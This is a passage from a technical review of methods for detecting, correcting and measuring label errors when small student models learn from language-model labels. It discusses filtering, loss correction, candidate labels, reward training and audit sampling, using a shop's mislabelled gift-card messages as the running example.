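A student model can check the labels with little extra effort, but the check isn't independent because the student learned from those same labels. Confident learning, a widely used method for finding label errors, compares each label with the probabilities from a model trained on the same dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines where this fails. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 labelled document images whose category boundaries nobody had specified, so its label errors are frequent and follow consistent patterns. A model trained on it learns the wrong convention and becomes confident in the wrong labels, and only human review could establish the error rate.

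Consensus-based retraining works well when the label errors are random. In this method, Das and colleagues retrain a model only on the examples where its prediction matches the given label. They randomised the labels deliberately, a technique used to protect the privacy of the people behind the data. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and AG News contains news articles in four. All figures are percentages.

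| Dataset | Labels correct | Examples kept | Kept labels correct | First model | Retrained on all predictions | Retrained on kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.4 | 11 | 76.1 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.3 | 34 | 91.6 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1 | 56 | 94.8 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| AG News | 32.5 | 28 | 61.8 | 54.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| AG News | 35.5 | 32 | 76.5 | 69.2 | 75.6 | 81.0 |
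| AG News | 42.5 | 38 | 89.6 | 79.1 | 82.2 | 84.3 |

A short calculation explains why the kept labels are so much cleaner. Suppose that a share a of the given labels and a share b of the predictions are correct, that their errors are independent, and that wrong labels are spread evenly over C classes. Two wrong labels then match only by chance, and the accuracy of the kept labels is

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (C − 1)].

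For the middle row of AG News, where 66.8% of the predictions were correct, this gives 76.9%. The results for all three rows are within half a point of the measured accuracy. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-100, it gives 90% instead of the measured 76%. Das and colleagues randomised those labels with a more elaborate method, and the network may also have memorised some of the wrong labels, which would make its predictions agree with them.

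The independence assumption fails completely for errors that the student copies. Suppose that 8% of the shop's labels are scattered errors and another 4% are the gift-card error, and that the student corrects all the scattered errors but copies all the gift-card errors. The consensus filter then removes every scattered error, which raises label accuracy from 88% to 95.7%. It keeps every gift-card error, and these now make up 4.3% of the remaining data.

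Das and colleagues also found that consensus worked better than selecting the examples on which the model was most confident. On the noisiest CIFAR-100 labels, accuracy was 25.0% with the confidence filter and 30.0% with consensus. But the confidence filter kept half of the examples and consensus kept only 11%, so the difference may come partly from how strict each filter was. When the CIFAR-100 errors were real mistakes by human annotators, consensus raised accuracy from 55.5% to 57.7%. The gain was smaller than in any of the tests with randomised errors, as one would expect if human errors are less random.

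Li and colleagues use the student in nearly the opposite way. Their system, LLKD, is the one described earlier that selects labels on which the teacher is confident and the student is still uncertain. Both thresholds follow running averages, overall and for each class, so they adapt as the student learns. On sentences from medical papers, the student reached the following accuracies:

- 69.0% with no selection
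- 70.4% with a random subset
- 71.2% when trained on the labels with the lowest teacher entropy
- 70.5% with a method that selects by student uncertainty alone
- 73.5% with LLKD

On one dataset, LLKD used 3.7% of the training examples that the student would otherwise have processed, counting repeats. On the other four, it used 10% to 34% and beat training without selection by 1.0 to 2.5 points.

Selecting examples the student is uncertain about could favour the teacher's confident errors, because a wrong label on a familiar type of message may make the student uncertain. A consensus filter would drop such a label, at least until the student had learned the error.

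### Comparing labels with those of similar examples

Thapaliya and colleagues, who found large differences in accuracy between groups of similar papers, built a method that tries to detect those differences without gold labels. They call it CANE, for Cluster-Aware Noise Estimation. The student is a graph neural network, and the method has five steps:

1. Divide the papers into clusters, twice as many as there are classes, and have the language model label the most typical papers in each. The budget is 50 labels per class.
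2. Use the first 40% of these labels to estimate reliability. For each labelled paper, find the labelled papers that are linked to it or have similar content, and calculate the share with the same label. The average of these shares for one label in one cluster is its reliability, R.
3. Train the student on the labelled papers and let it label others. Accept a label only if the student's probability exceeds a base threshold plus α(1 − R), where α is typically 0.3.
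4. Retrain the student and compare its predictions with the current labels. Where they differ, switch to the prediction if the share of labelled neighbours that support it exceeds 0.5 + 0.5R. Repeat until no labels change.
5. Train a final student on the result.

With a base threshold of 0.5, CANE accepts a new label only if the student's probability is above 0.53 where R is 0.9, or above 0.71 where R is 0.3. It changes an existing label only if more than 95% of the neighbours support the change where R is 0.9, or more than 65% where R is 0.3. CANE therefore accepts few new labels in unreliable regions but revises existing ones there more readily.

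*When Noise Meets Long-Tail* recommends the opposite, lowering the threshold for difficult classes. Lowering it makes sense when the student's confidence is low because it has trained on too few examples, and raising it makes sense when the labels themselves are bad. The shop could find out which problem it has by checking a small gold sample from the difficult class.

The correction loop ran for two to four rounds, and 83% to 98% of the label changes happened in the first. Thapaliya and colleagues logged 4,787 changes across five datasets and two types of student, with five runs of each. Of these changes, 56.8% recovered the true class, 23.0% overwrote a correct label, and the rest replaced one wrong label with another. Correction increased the number of correct labels in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and student. But it changed only about 12 to 52 labels per run, so it can't account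 for much of the final accuracy.

Removing the reliability estimate from both the threshold and the correction step lowered accuracy by only about half a point on average. Replacing it in the threshold with a simpler statistic, how much the student's confidence varied within each cluster, worked just as well. Having a threshold that differs between regions seems to matter more than exactly how the method sets it.

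Comparing a label with its neighbours' labels can expose an error only if the neighbours don't share it. On CiteSeer, correctly labelled papers had the same label as 79% of their neighbours, compared with 25% for mislabelled papers. On DBLP the figures were much closer, at 55% and 41%. CANE also overestimated the reliability of the Cora cluster mentioned earlier, where the wrong labels almost all agreed. The shop's gift-card messages would form such a cluster, and their wrong labels would make one another look correct.

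### Weighting labels instead of discarding them

A filter either keeps or discards each label. Rahman and Caragea (2025) object in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* that a rigid threshold excludes varied examples along with mislabeled ones. Their method, LG-CoTrain, keeps every label from the language model and gives doubtful ones less weight.

The method uses two students, and each first trains on a different half of the gold labels. After each pass, the method records the probability that each student gives to the language model's label for every unlabelled text. For each student and text, it then calculates the average of these probabilities, c, and their standard deviation, v. The students start afresh and train on the language model's labels. The weight of each text is the first student's c + v when the second student trains, and the second student's c − v when the first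 trains. Labels with steadily high probabilities therefore count heavily for both students, while those with steadily low probabilities count little. If both students have a c of 0.5 and a v of 0.4 for a text, its weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the two students learn different things from uncertain texts. Finally, each student trains on its half of the gold labels again, and the method averages their predictions.

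LG-CoTrain had an average error rate of 23.3% over five datasets, compared with 25.0% for its teacher, Microsoft's Phi-3. It beat the teacher on every dataset except film reviews. On three datasets where some classes were ten times as common as others, its error rate was 34.6%, compared with 36.6% for VerifyMatch, a method that blends doubtful machine-labelled examples with human-labelled ones.

Using weights lowered the error rate more than exchanging them did. On three of the datasets, the full method had an error rate of 33.0%. A single student that picked one of the two weights at random for each text had 33.9%, while two students trained on all the labels without weights had 37.2%. Replacing the language model's labels with gold ones lowered the error rate to 29.8%, so the weights did not remove all the damage from wrong labels.

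These students begin with some independent evidence, unlike a student trained only on the teacher's labels. If the gold labels include enough gift-card messages, a student can learn that they belong under returns and give "billing" a low probability. But the method keeps updating its averages while the students train on the teacher's labels. If a student starts at 0.1 for "billing" and then gives it 0.9 in each of nine passes, the average rises to 0.82, and the wrong label regains most of its weight. The shop would also have to train on gold messages it had reserved for testing.

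### Using a language model as a judge

A language model can also check a student's labels, as in design (d). Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Judged Self-Training for Named Entity Recognition*, apply this to finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. The student labels new text, and the language model judges which labels are good enough for the next round of training. Because the judge can be wrong too, they combine several sources of confidence and smooth the probabilities before selecting labels. They report better results than earlier methods on several datasets.

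Their prompt includes rules that the language model derives from the human-labelled examples. This may be the most useful part of the method for the shop. A judge that knows only the names of the four categories will probably approve "billing" for a gift-card message. If the gold examples put gift-card messages under returns, the derived rules might include this explicitly, and staff could read and correct the rules before the judge checks any labels.

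## Can a student be trained to resist wrong labels?

A student can be trained to resist wrong labels to some extent. A developer can keep every label but change how the student learns from it, for example by accounting for the labels the teacher often confuses, letting the teacher name several possible labels, or rewarding partial agreement with the teacher instead of training the student to copy it. These methods have made students more accurate, mostly where the labels were poor. But they rely on finding something that contradicts a wrong label, so the gift-card error would usually survive.

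Ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't protect the student from wrong labels, because a label has more effect when the student gives it a lower probability. Suppose the teacher mistakenly labels "Where is my parcel?" as billing, but the student has learned from similar messages and gives delivery a probability of 0.90 and billing 0.05. The gradient that raises the student's score for the labelled category has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the student already gives that category. The gradient is therefore 0.95 for the wrong label, whereas it would be 0.10 for the correct one.

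### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If the shop knew how often the teacher confuses each pair of categories, it could build those confusions into the loss. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two ways of doing this. Their forward correction uses the transition matrix T to turn the student's probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the teacher's labels, and compares those with the label ỹ:

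loss = −log Σᵢ pᵢ Tᵢỹ.

Forward correction multiplies the student's predicted probabilities by T, the matrix of the teacher's labeling error rates, before computing the loss. If the teacher labels 12% of returns as billing, a student that gives a message a 100% probability of being a return is scored as if it had predicted a billing label with 12% probability. Averaged over all returns, the loss is lowest when the student gives the correct label a probability of 100%. Backward correction instead multiplies the losses for the possible labels by the inverse of T, so that their average over the noisy labels equals the loss on the true labels. Forward correction usually worked better.

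Both versions need the matrix T, which Patrini and colleagues estimate by first training an ordinary network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find an example that the network assigns to that class with very high confidence and assume it truly belongs there. They then use the network's probabilities for that example as that class's row of T.

They tested this on film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. A plain network scored 58.1%, while forward correction scored 80.9% with the true matrix and 73.0% with the estimated one. Training on the original labels gave 86.7%. On photographs in 100 classes with 60% of the labels changed, correction with the true matrix raised accuracy from 17.1% to 68.4%, but correction with the estimated one lowered it to 15.9%. Researchers are still working on how to estimate the matrix, for example in *Estimation of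 the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026).

Even a perfectly estimated matrix fails when the teacher's reliability varies within a class. Of the database papers described earlier, gpt-3.5-turbo labeled 64.7% correctly overall but only 21.6% in its worst cluster. Suppose there is only one other class and the teacher never labels its papers "Database". With forward correction using the matrix for the whole class, the student would give "Database" a probability of 0.216 / 0.647, or 33%, in the worst cluster, so it would still choose the wrong class. A matrix for that cluster alone would give 0.216 / 0.216, or 100%.

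The shop can't find such a local matrix from the teacher's labels, because a group of returns messages that the teacher always labels as billing has the same labels as a group of real billing messages. The shop needs gold labels to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues also found that graph networks were more robust to errors that swap fixed pairs of classes than to a language model's errors. A language model's errors also favour a few wrong classes, but they depend on the text.

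Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *SLaM*, replace the single matrix with a separate reliability for each example. They use a small gold set to learn how the teacher's accuracy rises with its margin, the gap between its two largest probabilities. With two classes, if α is the estimated accuracy for an example and p is the student's probability for one class, the student trains as though it had predicted

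αp + (1 − α)(1 − p).

With more classes, the method spreads the second part over the teacher's most probable labels. On the 100-class photographs, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 42.7% with a teacher trained on 5,000 gold labels, but only from 63.5% to 64.0% with one trained on 17,500. The method relies on the teacher being less confident when it is wrong, so a teacher that confidently labels gift cards as billing would still get a high α.

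If several teachers label different parts of the archive, the student can also learn how far to trust each one. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, and learns the proportions for each annotator during training, without gold labels. On comments that crowd workers had checked for personal attacks, with one label per comment, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4%. This test used the 150 most reliable and the 150 least reliable workers, which favours the method. On emotion labels from equally good raters, accuracy barely improved. The paper did not test language models as annotators. Teachers that share an error would probably all look reliable on the messages they mislabel.

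*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks side by side without estimating reliability. In each small batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest and passes them to the other for training. Because networks tend to memorise individual errors late, the method keeps nearly all examples at first and discards more as training proceeds.

Han and colleagues tested co-teaching on handwritten digits after changing 45% of each digit's labels to one other digit. Accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 56.5% for plain training. Forward correction, using an estimated matrix of label-error rates, scored 0.24%, probably because the estimate had swapped each digit with its substitute. The label errors were artificial, and the researchers assumed that the noise rate was known.

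### Candidate labels from similar texts

Ye and colleagues, whose plain BERT students appeared earlier, designed a method called SiDyP for labels from language models. It has four steps:

1. Train BERT on the teacher's labels and record how its internal representation of each text changes. Texts that stay far from others with the same label, or whose distance varies a lot, become suspects. The estimated noise rate sets how many.
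2. For every text, look up the labels of the most similar texts that aren't suspects. If one label clearly dominates, keep only that label. If two labels together dominate, keep both, and otherwise keep them all, weighted by how common they are.
3. Train a diffusion model on the texts with a single candidate. The model learns to recover a label from random noise in small steps, given the text and the teacher's label.
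4. Let the diffusion model predict labels for the remaining texts. If its prediction is one of a text's candidates, raise that candidate's weight. Then draw a candidate according to the weights, train on it, and repeat.

The final prediction combines the two models:

P(y | x) = Σ P(ỹ | x) × P(y | ỹ, x),

where the sum runs over the labels ỹ that the teacher might give. BERT supplies the first factor and the diffusion model the second. The second factor works like a transition matrix in reverse, from the teacher's label to the true one, and it can vary with the text.

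Ye and colleagues compared SiDyP with plain BERT, Co-teaching and DyGen, an earlier method that also looks for suspect labels in this way. The table shows SiDyP's accuracy gains in percentage points, averaged over the prompts and teachers for each task.

| Task | Combinations of teacher and prompt | Gain over plain BERT | Gain over Co-teaching | Gain over DyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumClaim | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
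| TREC | 2 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 20News | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| SemEval | 10 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| All | 15 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |

SiDyP did best in all 15 combinations, but ten of them come from SemEval, where about half of the labels were wrong. When each task counts equally, its average gain over plain BERT falls to 4.6 points. On 20News, SiDyP scored 72.7%, below its teacher's 74.0%. Co-teaching, which had done so well on artificial errors, beat plain BERT by only one point on average.

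DyGen alone achieves much of SiDyP's gain over plain BERT. On SemEval, with Llama-3-70b's labels and no solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 51.6% with plain BERT to 60.9% with DyGen. SiDyP replaces DyGen's generative model with the diffusion model, which raised accuracy to 62.7%, and allows several candidates, which raised it to 64.3%. A team with limited engineering time could therefore try DyGen first, since it is simpler.

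Neither method would be likely to correct the gift-card error, because the most similar messages share it and "returns" might never become a candidate.

### Letting the teacher name several labels

A teacher that gives the wrong label often has the right one as its second choice. Xia and colleagues' method, CanDist, therefore lets the teacher give more than one label. One version of the prompt asks for further labels only if the teacher is unsure, and the other asks for all possible labels. On the TREC questions, GPT-3.5's single labels were right 71.1% of the time. When asked for all possible labels, it gave 1.7 on average, and these included the right one 89.1% of the time. Forty answers per question from the single-label prompt included the right label only 84.3% of the time.

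Training then has to narrow the candidates to one. At first, the student's training target divides the probability equally among them. After that, the target is the student's predicted probabilities for the candidates, rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if the teacher names returns and billing as candidates for a message, and the student gives returns 0.6, billing 0.2 and the other categories 0.2, the next target is 0.75 for returns and 0.25 for billing. If similar messages mostly support returns, the target moves further toward returns. The method sets aside messages for which the student's most probable label is not a candidate, and later trains on the student's label if its confidence becomes high enough.

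Xia and colleagues support this with the theorem mentioned earlier, in which the teacher and student are linear classifiers on fixed features. The teacher learns from noisy labels, then relabels the same examples. A student trained on single labels needs the correct label to lead each wrong one by a certain margin. If the student trains on the teacher's top two labels instead, the correct label only has to be the most common.

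The margin is needed because the teacher partly memorises the label of each example it trained on. If that label was wrong, the teacher may rank it first and the correct label second, so a list of its top two labels includes the correct one. Suppose the correct label has a 45% share and the most common wrong label has 40%. Keeping two candidates is then enough, but keeping only one fails if the required margin is more than five points.

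The theorem assumes unlimited data and that all examples within a class are equally similar to each other, so it can't describe a class with an easy region and a hard one. A language model also hasn't trained on a noisy copy of the shop's archive, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of why second choices are useful than as a guarantee.

The results below are accuracies on test texts. FreeAL is an earlier method that trains on single labels but limits the effect of suspect ones.

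| Task | Single labels, plain training | Single labels, FreeAL | Further labels if unsure | All possible labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (TREC) | 81.0 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 97.8 |
| Medical abstracts | 63.5 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| News articles | 88.3 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 92.3 |
| Sentences from medical papers | 67.7 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 84.5 |
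| Banking questions | 72.4 | 74.6 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 93.3 |

The average gain over FreeAL, the fairer baseline, is 0.9 points for the first prompt and 1.7 for the second. On the banking questions, even the better version closed less than a fifth of the gap between plain training and human labels.

The list of candidates didn't help much on its own. Without refined targets, the student scored 82.5% on TREC and 71.4% on the banking questions, about the same as with single labels. Asking GPT-3.5 to choose from its own list didn't help much either. Its choices were right for 71.0% of the TREC training texts, compared with 79.7% for the student's.

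CanDist could correct the gift-card error if the teacher sometimes listed returns as an alternative and the student treated gift-card messages as similar to other returns. If the teacher never listed returns, the student could recover that label only by predicting a label outside the list.

### Using pseudo-labels as rewards

Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, leave the labels unchanged and replace cross-entropy. They trained a speech recogniser on 54 hours of calls to banks, with transcripts from a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises

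loss = −Σ log P(ỹₜ | earlier words of ỹ, recording),

where t runs over the words or word parts of the teacher's transcript ỹ. Every wrong word is a target, and the student also learns to predict later words from a beginning that contains the error.

In the alternative, the student writes four transcripts of its own for each recording. Each transcript yᵢ earns a reward for its agreement with the teacher's:

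rᵢ = 1 − WER(yᵢ, ỹ).

WER is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference. The group-relative advantage compares each reward with the other three:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes transcripts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. This algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from work on teaching language models to reason.

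An error in the teacher's label cancels out if the student never produces it. Suppose a caller says "my card was declined", the teacher writes "my car was declined", and none of the student's four attempts contains "car".

| Student's transcript | Reward against the teacher's transcript | Reward against a correct transcript | Difference from the mean, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| my card was declined | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
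| my card is declined | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| my card was decline | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| my card was the client | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The teacher's mistake lowers every reward by 0.25, so the advantages are the same as with a correct transcript. If one attempt did contain "car", it would earn extra reward and the student would learn the error. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the mechanism self-limiting rather than self-correcting.

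The tests used four sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, as the teacher. All figures are word error rates in percent. The first column is for the training transcripts, and the others are for students on test calls.

| Source of transcripts | Errors in the transcripts | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then rewards | Rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.42 | 32.11 | 22.77 | 14.06 |
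| Whisper Small | 17.23 | 20.23 | 17.39 | 12.71 |
| Whisper Medium | 16.61 | 18.11 | 17.17 | 12.58 |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.61 | 17.21 | 16.31 | 12.17 |
| Human transcribers | – | 10.27 | 9.49 | 10.78 |

Each extra point of error in the transcripts added 1.31 points to the student's error with fine-tuning and 0.16 with rewards. These slopes depend heavily on Whisper Tiny, since the other three teachers' error rates are within three points of one another. But rewards worked better than fine-tuning with every teacher, and the student trained with rewards on the worst transcripts did better than the one fine-tuned on the best. Fine-tuning was slightly better with human transcripts, so the advantage of rewards comes from resistance to errors. Rewards also worked better on calls about healthcare and insurance.

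With reward training, the student copied 27% of the teacher's wrong words in transcripts with eleven or more errors, and 68% in transcripts with just one. The 27% figure in the abstract is therefore the best case. With fine-tuning, the student copied nearly all of the wrong words in both kinds of transcript.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the small chance of reproducing many errors at once. That doesn't quite fit, because they counted wrong words individually, and the chance of copying one shouldn't fall just because there are others. Another possibility is that the wrong word determines which of the student's attempts wins when the transcript is nearly perfect, because it is the main difference between them, whereas in a bad transcript many other differences also affect the result.

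The cancellation was also far from complete. Before reward training, a given wrong word appeared in 10% to 30% of the student's attempts. Up to 34% of groups of four attempts would contain the word at least once at the lowest rate, and up to 76% at the highest.

The method failed when the student couldn't yet write the target language. Kumar and colleagues' student had learned only English, and it transcribed Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Serbian as English-like sounds in Latin letters. Every attempt had a word error rate above 100%, so the highest reward went to whichever attempt happened to look most like the target language. Brief fine-tuning solved this, and training with rewards then lowered the character error rate in all four languages, including from 58.8% to 49.9% in Vietnamese.

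Fine-tuning on the teacher's noisy labels before reward training did harm when the student could already write the language. The fine-tuned student used the teacher's wrong words in more than 95% of its attempts. Because the attempts were nearly identical, the standard deviation of their rewards fell from 0.06–0.09 to about 0.01, which left the student little to learn from. A team that wants to try reward training would therefore do better to start with a student that hasn't trained on the noisy labels.

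### Would rewards work for sorting messages?

Most of Kumar and colleagues' teachers were speech recognisers, but two, Phi-4 Multimodal and Audio Flamingo 3, were language models that accept audio. When the student learned from these two models' transcripts, training with rewards lowered its error rate by 2.5 and 3.1 points compared with fine-tuning. This suggests that the type of teacher matters little, though the type of label probably matters more.

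When a wrong word in a transcript cancels out, the student can still learn from the rest of the transcript, but a category label has no other part to learn from. If the teacher files a message under billing and none of the student's four answers is billing, all four earn zero and the student learns nothing from the message. That prevents harm, but it works like a filter that drops labels the student is unlikely to produce.

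With only four categories, the student will also often produce the wrong label by chance. A student that gives billing a probability of 0.05 includes it in 19% of groups of four, and one that guesses at random includes it in 68%. If each matching answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, then with large groups the average push towards the teacher's label is

√(p(1 − p)),

compared with 1 − p for cross-entropy. For the parcel message at the start of this section, the push towards billing falls from 0.95 to 0.22, while the push from a correct delivery label rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Rewards would thus protect a student that already sorts most messages correctly. The protection is weaker for a beginner and vanishes once the student gives the wrong label a probability of one half.

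Experiments on mathematics problems support this distinction. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model with GRPO after replacing some of the correct answers. The replacements were either strings the model was unlikely to write or wrong answers it had just produced. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six sets of problems. With 90% of the answers replaced, training on the unlikely strings still raised the score to 36.2%, but training on the model's own mistakes lowered it to 21.7%. In a task with four categories, the student can produce nearly every wrong label.

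With half of the answers replaced by the model's own mistakes, selecting examples with a small loss, the idea behind Co-teaching, cut the score from 35.5% to 18.1%. Yang and colleagues explain that under GRPO a small loss often means that all the attempts were right or all were wrong, so the model learns little from the example. Replacing a suspect answer with the model's majority answer, once that answer had become steadily more common during training, raised the score to 41.9%.

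Rewards would be least useful against the gift-card error, because the student would always earn a reward for answering "billing" to such a message and never for answering "returns". Rewards look more promising if the shop wants a longer output, such as a record of the product, the problem and the refund requested, because the student could still learn from the other fields when one is wrong.

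## How can label errors be measured with few human labels?

A few hundred gold labels are enough to estimate the overall error rate. To find errors in rare categories or small groups of similar messages, the shop has to pick the messages to check with those groups in mind. Staff also have to label the messages without seeing the machine's answers. The shop can then use a small random gold sample to correct totals calculated from many machine labels, and researchers have begun to use the same correction in training.

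A test on the teacher's labels, however large, measures only agreement with the teacher. For this reason, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, kept the teacher's labels out of their benchmark. Their students decide whether a chatbot prompt is harmful and, if so, which of seven kinds of harm it involves. The teacher, the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, labelled about 97,000 training prompts. The 6,361 test prompts and their labels come from public datasets.

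| Model | Macro F1, standard prompts | Macro F1, adversarial prompts | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| Word and character counts | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |

DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, scored slightly above the teacher on the adversarial prompts, though the difference could be due to chance. No student could have outscored the teacher if the test had been scored against the teacher's own labels, because the teacher would have matched all of them.

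The simplest classifier, based on word and character counts, was the best student on the standard prompts but flagged a quarter of harmless prompts. The standard and adversarial sets contain only harmful prompts, so testing on them alone would have missed these false alarms. The shop's test set should likewise include messages that mention a broken product but are about something else.

The benchmark has its own weaknesses. The researchers mapped each dataset's categories onto their seven without checking the mapping against human judgement. All the stronger models did badly on harmful advice, with F1 scores between 0.29 and 0.42. The researchers attribute this to the category's definition, but a faulty mapping could also cause the low scores. They also chose the teacher by its score on the benchmark, which slightly biases the comparison in its favour.

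### Why a rare category needs cleaner labels

Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages report a safety hazard, such as an overheating battery. The teacher flags all 100 of them but also wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. It labels 98% of all messages correctly, but only 100 of the 298 messages it flags (34%) report a hazard.

A perfect classifier tested on these labels would appear to miss two thirds of the hazards. The test would rank it below a student that copied every false alarm, because that student would appear to find every hazard.

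Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated how a language model's label errors distort the measured accuracy of medical diagnosis systems in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. When a disease affected 10% of patients, and the language model found every case but also flagged 10% of healthy patients, a perfect diagnostic system appeared to find only 53% of cases. (The abstract gives this figure for a model that flags 5% of healthy patients, but that rate would produce 69%.) When a disease affects 90% of patients, the distortion comes instead from cases the language model misses, which make a perfect system appear to raise many false alarms.

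In most of these simulations, the language model and the diagnostic system err independently, which makes a good system look worse than it is. A student trained on the language model's labels shares many of the model's errors, so the student may look better than it is.

The same arithmetic applies to systems already in use. *ESR Essentials* describes an approved algorithm for spotting unexpected blood clots in the lungs. The algorithm finds 94% of these clots and wrongly flags 5% of scans without one. At a hospital where 3% of scans show such a clot, 63% of the scans it flags have no such clot.

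*Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* compared hospital records of diabetes in pregnancy with more reliable ones. The hospital records wrongly gave the diagnosis to 2.3% of women without the condition, but these false diagnoses made up 18.5% of all recorded diagnoses. Correcting the training labels barely changed the performance of a model that predicts the condition early in pregnancy. Correcting the test labels raised the model's measured average precision, a score for how well it ranks real cases above the others. The result may not carry over to a language model's labels, because the study used a simple model and errors from hospital records. It still suggests correcting the test set first when staff time is short.

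### How many messages should staff check?

If staff check n randomly chosen labels and find an error rate e, the 95% interval is roughly

e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n).

With 400 human labels and an error rate of 15%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,900 labels.

A group that makes up 5% of the archive contributes only about 20 of the 400 messages. If three of those 20 labels are wrong, the group's true error rate could be anything from 3% to 38%. Even if all 20 are right, that is weak evidence of a low error rate, because a group with a 14% error rate would produce the same result one time in twenty.

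The shop's 600 gold messages would include about 24 on gift cards. All 24 labels are wrong, so anyone who grouped the mistakes by subject would see the error. A similar error affecting only 0.3% of messages would not appear in the sample at all one time in six. Otherwise it would usually cause one to three mistakes, too few to stand out. In the whole archive, it would cause 600 wrong labels.

The shop can do better by dividing the archive into groups of similar messages and checking some from each. With 20 groups, 600 gold labels allow 30 per group. To get the overall error rate, the shop weights each group's rate by the group's share of the archive:

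overall error = Σ (share of group k) × (error rate in group k).

This usually makes the overall figure somewhat less precise, because small groups take up more of the sample than their size warrants.

How messages are sampled should also depend on the teacher's label. In the hazard example, a random sample of 100 messages would include only about three that the teacher had flagged. Checking 100 flagged messages instead would reveal about 66 false alarms. Staff would still have to check some unflagged messages to find hazards that the teacher missed.

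These calculations assume that errors are independent. In *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026), a language model graded the individual steps of mathematical solutions, and steps from the same problem tended to share errors. Accounting for this roughly tripled the standard errors. Messages from the same customer, or written with the same template, could also share errors, and the shop would then underestimate its standard errors if it treated them as independent.

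The gold labels need checking too. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* reports that a second check of 200 gold-labelled test cases found eight that needed at least one correction. Most of the mistakes were omissions or wrongly marked phrases.

### An audit of each round

If students label data for later rounds, the shop needs a fixed gold test set that it doesn't use to choose the prompt, the confidence threshold or the stopping round. If it tested ten students on the same 300 messages, each with a true accuracy of 88% and independent errors, the best would score about 91% on average. Successive students make similar errors, so the actual overestimate would be smaller, but making these choices on a separate validation set keeps it out of the test score.

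The test set shows whether the student is getting worse, but not what is happening to the training labels. Staff need fresh samples of the labels that the latest round added, changed and kept to see that.

Suppose a student model relabels 50,000 messages and changes 4,000 of the labels. Staff label 200 of the messages whose labels changed and 200 of those whose labels stayed the same, then compare their own labels with the old and new ones.

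| What happened to the label | Found in the sample | Estimate for all 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, now right | 110 of 200 changed | 2,200 |
| Right, now wrong | 60 of 200 changed | 1,200 |
| Wrong, now wrong in another way | 30 of 200 changed | 600 |
| Wrong, and kept | 20 of 200 kept | 4,600 |
| Right, and kept | 180 of 200 kept | 41,400 |

The round lowered the error rate from 14.8% to 12.8%, a net gain of about 1,000 correct labels (95% interval roughly 500 to 1,500). A random sample of 200 from all the labels would have included only about 16 that had changed, too few to tell whether the changes helped.

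The audit also gives the two rates used in the earlier calculation of how errors change over repeated rounds. The student corrected about 30% of the wrong labels and replaced 2.8% of the right ones with wrong ones. If both rates stayed the same, the error rate would settle near 8.7%. The 30% is rough because it depends on only 20 wrong labels found among those the student kept.

The gift-card error would appear among both the kept labels, where the shop could find it by sampling group by group, and the new labels given to previously unlabelled messages. The shop should count wrong labels as well as calculate their share, because an error can spread to many more messages without raising the error rate, as the gift-card error does in design (b). An error can also spread to groups of similar messages. If the teacher filed messages about discount vouchers correctly but a later student files them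 under billing, the student has probably extended the gift-card pattern to them.

### Why auditors shouldn't see the machine's label

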